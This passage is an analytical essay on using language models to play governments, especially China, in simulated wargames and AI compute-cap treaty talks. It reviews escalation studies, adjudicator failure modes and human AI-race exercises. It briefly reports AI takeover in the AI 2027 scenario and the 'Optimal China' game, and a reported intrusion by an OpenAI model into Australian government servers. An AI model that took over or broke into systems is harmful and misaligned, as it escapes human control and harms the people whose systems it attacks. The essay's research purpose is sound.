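This looks like bad news for a compute cap, which would require both governments to give something up. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also be a cause, because every game had a winner and the eight concessions ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, so they seem to have offered nothing in return. A treaty is an exchange, so a model that never concedes without getting something back might still accept inspections in Beijing if the United States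 accepted them too.

### The role or the model

Payne describes Claude as "a calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 as "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini as "the madman". If those descriptions are right, a planner who has Gemini play Beijing will learn mainly how Gemini behaves, rather than how the Chinese government would.

Good evidence supports this view. The models kept their styles whichever country they led. In an earlier tournament with nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, Payne and Alloui-Cros found Google's models ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. Those models were older and the game had no countries or leaders, so the similarity in styles is hard to explain by a role prompt.

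The "madman" came partly from the briefing, which described the leader of the second country as unpredictable, with an intuitive style and plenty of bravado. When Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a deliberate tool, it was repeating its instructions. Claude, playing the same leader, also wrote in its first turn about how a reputation for unpredictability could be useful. Payne says that the players' views of one another, including that Gemini was "erratic", emerged organically, but GPT-5.2 explicitly based that judgement on the leadership profile.

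The role introduced unpredictability as a theme, but how much it featured in play depended largely on the model. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

The games that each model played against itself suggest the same conclusion. Claude's game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40 turns. This is only a hint, because each model played just one such game and the crises were apparently different. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes another limitation, which is that all the games were in English.

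A treaty simulation could separate the influence of the model from that of the leader profile by having every model play both Washington and Beijing, with each of several leader profiles, under the same scenario. If acceptance of the compute cap varied by 10 percentage points between profiles and by 50 between models, the simulation would provide very little evidence about Chinese leaders, even if the statements sounded Chinese.

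### Goals and a few words in the prompt

Worries about escalation go back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, one model played all eight simulated nations, choosing from 27 preset actions over 14 simulated days, and a separate model call described the consequences. Most of the five models tested escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and sudden rises in escalation were hard to predict. All five models are now obsolete, but later researchers have reused the design.

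Elbaum and Panter picked a small model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut violent moves by more than 80%, as did using a low sampling temperature.

Without any remedy, the average daily score was 6.37 over the whole game but 11.1 on the last day, so conflict built up as the record grew. The de-escalation instruction reduced the score by 57% over the whole game but by only 42% on the last day. Low temperature reduced it by 48% over the whole game and 40% on the last day. Temperature stays the same however long the record gets, so the weaker effect at the end probably doesn't come from models losing track of their instructions. More likely, even a cautious player responds to the hostile acts that the eight nations have already committed.

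Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. A simple way to reduce escalation is good news for a model that advises officials, but it is more of a warning for one that plays an adversary, because an instruction that makes the simulated Chinese government calmer does not make it more realistic.

League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives drive escalation more than the model's disposition. In their border crisis, nuclear use came only after they told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. A menu of preset moves cannot explain that change, because every version used free-form moves. If the same models played throughout, training text cannot fully explain it either. Training text could still contribute, because an order to win may lead a model to draw on the coercive strategies that, as Panda and Reddie argue, fill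 the writing on nuclear war.

League and Dawson contrast their peaceful runs with Payne's games, 95% of which they say involved tactical nuclear use. In Payne's main results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. The figures may be compatible, because a game counts as nuclear if either side uses a weapon, but signalling is very different from use.

### When the adjudicator escalates

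Players are not the only source of escalation. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, point out that in an open-ended wargame a model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes true in the game. They name five failure modes. In talks on a compute cap, each might look like this:

- **Decision laundering:** an official who already opposes the treaty cites Beijing's simulated refusal as independent support.
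- **Adjudication opacity:** inspectors find a hidden data centre, and nobody can reconstruct why the adjudicator ruled that they did.
- **Role collapse:** the model stops reasoning as Beijing and accepts inspections because balance sounds good.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication:** both governments make modest moves, and the adjudicator's account turns them into a crisis.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** neither side thinks of anything outside the usual options, such as a cap that rises each year.

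Role collapse is hardest to notice when it produces a pleasing result. Few organisers would investigate a successful treaty as closely as a simulated war, although either could come from a fault in the model.

Readers can easily mistake escalation by the adjudicator for a player's choice. Suppose Washington announces a routine review of some chip licences and Beijing files a protest. The adjudicator writes that markets have plunged and that crowds in Shanghai are demanding retaliation. Next turn, the simulated Beijing bans mineral exports. A reader of the transcript sees an aggressive China, even though the adjudicator introduced the pressure to retaliate. Instructions to include unexpected consequences, such as Snow Globe's, make this more likely.

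Payne's games contain a real example, although a rule caused it rather than a second model. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way, and Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out war. In one of GPT-5.2's games, the model announced and chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the program raised to all-out war. One of Payne's footnotes nevertheless treats all-out war as the model's own choice and contrasts it with the model's description of the strike as limited. Payne designed the rule and still made this mistake, so a busy official reading a summary could easily make it too.

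Researchers can measure the adjudicator's influence by saving the players' moves and having several adjudicators each rule on them. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) adapts this method from traditional wargaming. If one adjudicator reports a crisis after the licence review and four report an uneventful week, the crisis came from the ruling. The comparison works for only one turn at a time, because different rulings would lead the players to different next moves.

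Matlin and Riedl argue that no wargame that uses language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument with evidence that outsiders can check. Until such a case exists, they think open-ended games should be used to stress-test the models that influence decisions. This standard is reasonable for anyone who intends to cite a simulation as a reason to offer or withhold a treaty, though it is demanding for a planner who only wants a list of possible Chinese objections.

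### Too mild and too aggressive

Stanford researcher Jacquelyn Schneider told Politico, according to The Decoder, that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," comparing the models in her team's wargames to an American general known for his aggression. The specialists who reviewed the simulated Russia in the Arctic exercise complained that it was not aggressive enough. Both can be right, because language models behave very differently under different conditions.

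| Study | Goal or instruction | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbaum and Panter | National objectives | 27 preset actions | Conflict builds up over 14 days |
| Elbaum and Panter | The same, plus an instruction to think about de-escalation | 27 preset actions | Average escalation 57% lower |
| Payne, GPT-5.2 | Crisis without a deadline | 30 preset actions | Mostly restraint, but no concessions |
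| Payne, GPT-5.2 | Crisis with a deadline | 30 preset actions | Tactical nuclear use in every game |
| League and Dawson | Players set their own goals | Free-form | No war |
| League and Dawson | One side must settle the dispute on its terms | Free-form | Nuclear use |

Within each study, behaviour changed while the type of move, menu or free-form, stayed the same. Both types have produced restraint and escalation, so menus cannot be the main cause of these shifts. Goals, deadlines and short instructions are more likely causes. The Arctic role prompt, which penalised escalation, is consistent with this explanation. Menus may still explain some of the difference between studies, particularly if they offer many ways to attack and no way to bargain.

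The format may also encourage escalation regardless of who plays. Drinkall cites Emery's 2021 hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the moral consequences of conflict. League and Dawson write that wargames also bias players towards action in a way that real crises do not. A simulated government has to make a move every turn, even when a real one could leave an unwelcome treaty proposal unanswered for a year.

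These explanations are incomplete. Given the same prompts, Claude reached about the same high level of escalation with and without a deadline, while GPT-5.2's behavior changed completely. A model that avoids escalation is also not necessarily willing to compromise. GPT-5.2 held back for dozens of turns without ever offering a concession, so a negotiator could not have inferred from its restraint what it might accept.

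In talks on the compute cap, the deadline is probably the most useful thing to vary. Real talks often have one, such as a summit or the expected completion of a rival's next large model. A team could run the same talks with no end date, with a fixed last round and with a last round hidden from the players. If the model playing Beijing accepts inspections only near an announced final round, the team should repeat the test with other models before anyone uses the result to plan a summit.

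## Decisions no government has yet faced

Researchers can measure how a deadline or a change of model alters a simulated Beijing's answer on the compute cap, but they have no real answer to compare it with, because the events at the centre of these scenarios have never happened. No government has had to decide what to do while a rival was close to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work), and none has signed a verified limit on AI training.

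The model therefore has to extrapolate from other decisions. A stronger model may extrapolate better, but it cannot supply the missing outcome.

Some parts of the decision are more familiar than others:

| Part of the decision | Nearest precedent | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting foreign inspectors | International inspections at Chinese civil nuclear plants | China chooses which plants to offer |
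| Accepting a limit while behind | The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, 1946 | One case, eighty years old, from another country |
| Giving up a weapon in exchange for the same from a rival | The INF Treaty on missiles, 1987 | Missiles do not also run offices and factories |
| Weighing the danger of losing control of AI | None | – |

In the Baruch Plan, the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, but four decades later it let American inspectors into its missile bases. A model could use the first case to justify predicting that China would reject a compute cap, or the second to justify predicting that it would accept one. Past cases improved the predictions in PolicyCast, but for a compute cap someone must first decide which past case is relevant.

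### Arms control, policy papers and fiction

Besides the history of nuclear arms control, the model can draw on think-tank papers and fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known fictional scenario intended as a forecast. In its version of mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company is about six months behind the leading American one. The General Secretary commits to the race and begins to nationalise AI research. Most new chips go to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence plans to steal an American model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and some party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

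A language model told to play a Beijing that is eight months behind in the AI race may have learned from *AI 2027* what such a government does next. This is a problem when an analyst cites the simulation as support for the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, so players' ideas about China helped shape the scenario. The scenario then became available as training text, and a simulated Beijing can now repeat those ideas. An analyst who reports that "a simulation independently found that China would steal the model" may be counting the same guess twice. *AI 2027* does not claim to rest on precedent. Its introduction calls the forecast an impossible task and says its subject departs further from past cases than a third world war would.

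A short calculation shows how little such a simulation may add. Suppose that a planner thinks it 50% likely that Beijing would attempt the theft. If it would, there is a 90% chance that most runs of the simulation end in theft. If it would not, the chance is still 80%, because the model has learned the same story either way. The planner then sees theft in most runs:

probability of theft = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

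The simulation should raise the planner's estimate from 50% to 53%, however many times it runs. Results from other models trained on the same story would add less evidence than they seem to.

A language model playing Beijing may accept a compute cap because it was trained on papers by people who want one, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Citing its acceptance as support for a treaty could then be circular. To measure this effect, researchers could train one copy of a small open model on a collection of AI race scenarios and treaty proposals and another on unrelated text, then have both play Beijing. A large difference between the copies would show that such writing can change a simulated government's decisions.

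### Reasoning from interests

Some answers about a new decision are better than others, even without a precedent. China's leaders will still want to stay in power, advanced chips will still be scarce, and ministries will still compete. A model can use this information to rule out some answers. For example, Beijing is unlikely to accept inspections of Chinese data centres if American ones are exempt.

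Game theory offers a more formal way to reason about new cases. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would harm both states. In the race that Pham and colleagues studied, only the winner could suffer a setback.

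A simplified version shows how the reasoning works. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each state C. The states are equally capable, but one that races beats one that pauses 80% of the time (an invented figure). The expected values are:

- both pause: 0.5
- race while the rival pauses: 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.68 − 0.12C
- pause while the rival races: 0.2 − 0.12C
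- both race: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C

If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once C is above 1.5. If the rival races, pausing is better only when C is above 7.5. This produces three of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Best choice for each state | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Race, whatever the rival does | Preemption |
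| 1.5 to 7.5 | Do the same as the rival | Trust |
| Above 7.5 | Pause, whatever the rival does | Safe Harmony |

In the fourth, Subversion, the leading state pauses, but the one behind sees a chance to overtake it and races. A mutual pause becomes much easier to sustain if the loser keeps half the value of a win, because the first threshold in the simplified version then drops from 1.5 to 0.25.

This reasoning does not need a precedent, but the answer depends on how bad Chinese leaders think a loss of control would be, which outsiders do not know. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see the danger as serious. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. That poll is weak evidence of what China's leaders think. Two of the seven researchers on Roussel's team are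 affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

A language model playing Beijing has the same gap in its knowledge, unless the role prompt states how much the leaders fear losing control.

Human experts lack a precedent too, since no China specialist has seen Beijing respond to a compute cap. It would therefore be unfair to reject a model for lacking one. However, a specialist may know officials personally and can explain which facts would change a forecast. A model can also list such facts, but researchers would have to change them in the prompt to find out whether its answer depends on them.

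### How people have played AI races

The closest available comparison comes from exercises in which people play out an AI race.

| Exercise | Games | Who decides for China |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A team of players |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | The scenario's script |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | No player |
| AI Futures, with a cautious America or China | 2 | A player |

Intelligence Rising has the longest record. Teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen, and the paper identifies twelve recurring patterns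 from their answers.

Companies usually sided with their own country's government. Espionage was widespread, and players often stole model weights or algorithms. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, but when one side fell behind, it often used military action to stop the leader from deploying its system. Players reached agreements to slow down, mostly when governments imposed them, but they struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other. This suggests that a simulation of a compute cap treaty should continue for several rounds after the signing, when a government could start to cheat.

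The patterns are the facilitators' impressions, not counts of events in each game. The game is also designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and that aim may influence which outcomes its rules make likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that running the games made them more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. Playing or running a game can therefore strengthen beliefs that its designers partly built into it, much as a simulation can strengthen belief in a scenario that came from the language model's training text.

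The facilitators also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, and playing a Chinese leader is presumably harder for them. Players generally portrayed China as more consistent and rational about reducing risk than America, which had to cope with elections. That may reflect a real difference between the two systems or just how outsiders imagine one-party rule.

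RAND, an American research organisation, asks a narrower question in its Day After AGI exercises. Participants act as senior US officials and advise the president on how to respond to a scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already passed a threshold for AGI and asks for government support.

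Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. These disagreements match two of the unknowns in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. Experienced people can evidently read the same briefing and reach opposite conclusions, so a simulated government that gives the same answer in every run understates the real uncertainty.

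The second RAND scenario starts with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A much smaller real case became public in September 2026, when Australia's government disclosed that an OpenAI model had broken into its servers. *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, argues that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of hostile action by an AI system without a political decision behind it. The RAND exercise prepared participants for that kind of problem, but not for predicting Beijing's response, because nobody played China.

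The AI Futures exercises included a Chinese player. In one game, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international pause, and humanity easily kept control. In another, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, but it could not secure a pause, and the AIs easily took over.

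A participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the United States offers a pause, it gives up a race it is probably winning, so China has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. If China makes the offer, it has little that an unwilling United States wants while it is in the lead. In the game, even Brazil would not back the Chinese proposal because it feared opposing the United States. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one person involved thought China could have played more aggressively.

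Two games with different assumptions cannot show that a Chinese initiative would fail, but they suggest a test that most simulations omit, in which Beijing proposes the compute cap and Washington responds. If a model playing Beijing objects to foreign inspectors on sovereignty grounds when Washington proposes them, but not when Beijing does, researchers should ask whether Chinese leaders would change their minds so easily.

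None of these exercises' results can be treated as the right answers for a model, because the designers decide how fast AI improves, how dangerous it is and when the game begins. Many players also know the same papers and scenarios that appear in training text, so a model's agreement with the players would be weak evidence that it is right.

### A dated forecast from autumn 2026

Before a government faces a larger decision on AI, researchers can test a simulation of it on smaller AI decisions whose outcomes are known. American policy in autumn 2026 is one example.

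| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 September | Trump called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a hoax |
| 23–25 September | Xi visited Washington, and both governments agreed to hold AI talks and set up a channel for AI incidents |
| 29 September | Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies |
| 4 October | Trump announced an AI task force |
| 19 November | Trump rejected "robust regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen |

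The first date comes from the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), and AFP, in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) date the accord to 29 September. The task force's date comes from the Washington Examiner.

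The summit during Xi's visit (dates in Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026) did not produce a limit on AI training. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), it produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what warnings each side would give.

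Suppose that researchers had asked two simulated versions of the US government for forecasts on 15 September, the day after the hoax posts. The "literal" version assumes that Trump will act on those posts. The "flexible" version expects him to oppose binding rules but to welcome agreements that he can present as his own achievement. All the forecasts in this table are invented:

| Question | Outcome | Literal | Flexible |
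|---|---|---|---|
| Will Trump sign a safety accord with AI companies by 31 October? | Yes | 10% | 60% |
| Will Washington and Beijing agree on a channel for AI incidents by 31 October? | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| Will Trump announce an AI task force by 31 October? | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| Will the two countries sign a limit on AI training by 30 November? | No | 5% | 5% |
| Will Trump speak against AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit? | Yes | 90% | 80% |
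| **Average squared error** | | **0.45** | **0.12** |

Each error is the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The literal version would have scored worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

The questions were written with hindsight, which makes the flexible version look better than it should. It is easy to see a consistent policy in these events after the fact. Basu summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves, which is compatible with rejecting regulation in November. On 15 September, it might have seemed equally plausible that Trump would refuse to sign anything that mentioned safety. Researchers therefore need to record the questions and answers in advance.

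The exact date of a forecast matters too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met. A forecast of the line on 15 September would deserve some credit, while the same forecast on the morning of the summit would mostly repeat the news.

Careless wording can make a forecast impossible to score. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes Trump from White House pool reports as opposing "any form of robust regulation", and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust". But Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), citing CBS News, and Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye"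 karşı çıktı* (2026) give the phrase as "globalist regulation". The two words sound alike, so somebody may have misheard. A forecast that Trump would reject international regulation of AI would be correct if he said "globalist", but its score would be in doubt if he said "robust".

The summit documents contain similar traps. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next talks "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising them "in November 2026". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that the talks had not yet happened as of 17 November. A forecast of talks before November was therefore wrong, but a forecast of talks by the end of the month was still open. The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for all AI, so a program searching for talks on superintelligence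 could count this general dialogue by mistake. Researchers should name the official text that will settle each question and say how they will proceed if the two governments' texts differ.

Five questions are too few to rank two models, particularly when a single attitude of Trump's affects most of them. A longer series could also cover Beijing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called at Shenzhen for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety. Researchers could ask a simulated Beijing whether China will propose a shared definition of an AI incident, warn Washington about one of its own models, or offer to exchange information on large training runs.

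Even a good record on such questions would be limited evidence that a model can predict how a government would respond to a compute cap. Governments give up little by making speeches, holding talks or signing voluntary accords, while a cap would stop training runs they consider valuable. A poor record would be more informative. If a model playing China's government cannot predict whether China will attend a meeting on AI, planners have little reason to trust it on whether China would let inspectors into its data centres.

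### Uses that do not depend on a correct forecast

A planner can use a simulated government without believing its predictions. The simplest use is to list possible replies, as in the military games, where people could judge each suggestion on its merits. Models can miss strategies, so even a long list may be incomplete, and human exercises help to show what it leaves out. The Chinese player in "Optimal China", for example, looked for allies. If a simulated Beijing never does this, or never signs a treaty in order to cheat, the planner should add those moves.

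Planners can also vary an assumption that nobody can settle. One set of briefings could state that Chinese leaders see a 1% chance of losing control of advanced AI, and others could put it at 15% or 50%. If the simulated Beijing becomes more willing to accept the cap as the stated chance rises, planners learn how the decision might depend on that belief, but not which belief China's leaders hold. If its answers do not change, planners should find out why before using the model for anything else. The model may have ignored the briefing, or it may be refusing for a reason unrelated to the danger.

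Perhaps the most valuable use is to look for treaty clauses that fail under many different versions of China. A team would ask specialists who disagree to write several profiles, then test each clause with all of them. These invented figures show how many times in 100 runs the simulated Beijing accepts:

| Inspection clause | China fears losing control of AI | China wants parity with the United States | China expects American cheating |
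|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit only Chinese sites | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Inspectors visit both countries' sites | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| Both countries' sites, but only Americans serve as inspectors | 25 | 8 | 2 |

The first and third clauses do badly under every profile, so the drafters should read the objections and probably rewrite both clauses. They don't need to know which profile is right, as long as the objections make sense. How well the second clause does depends on the profile, so specialists could concentrate on whether China's leaders expect American cheating. The drafters could also look for a way to reassure those leaders, such as letting Chinese inspectors choose which American data centres to visit.

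The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains clauses worth testing in this way, such as its low limit on unmonitored chips. A model playing the Chinese government might generate the objection that this limit would put hundreds of university laboratories under inspection, or that the police and the army would have to reveal where they keep their computers. The drafters can check both objections against public information about Chinese computing and ask specialists about anything it doesn't settle.

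This kind of test is better at finding bad clauses than at confirming good ones. One sound objection justifies changing a clause, even if the simulated government that raised it is unrealistic in other ways. Acceptance under every profile is much weaker evidence, because all the profiles may omit whatever would make the real government refuse.
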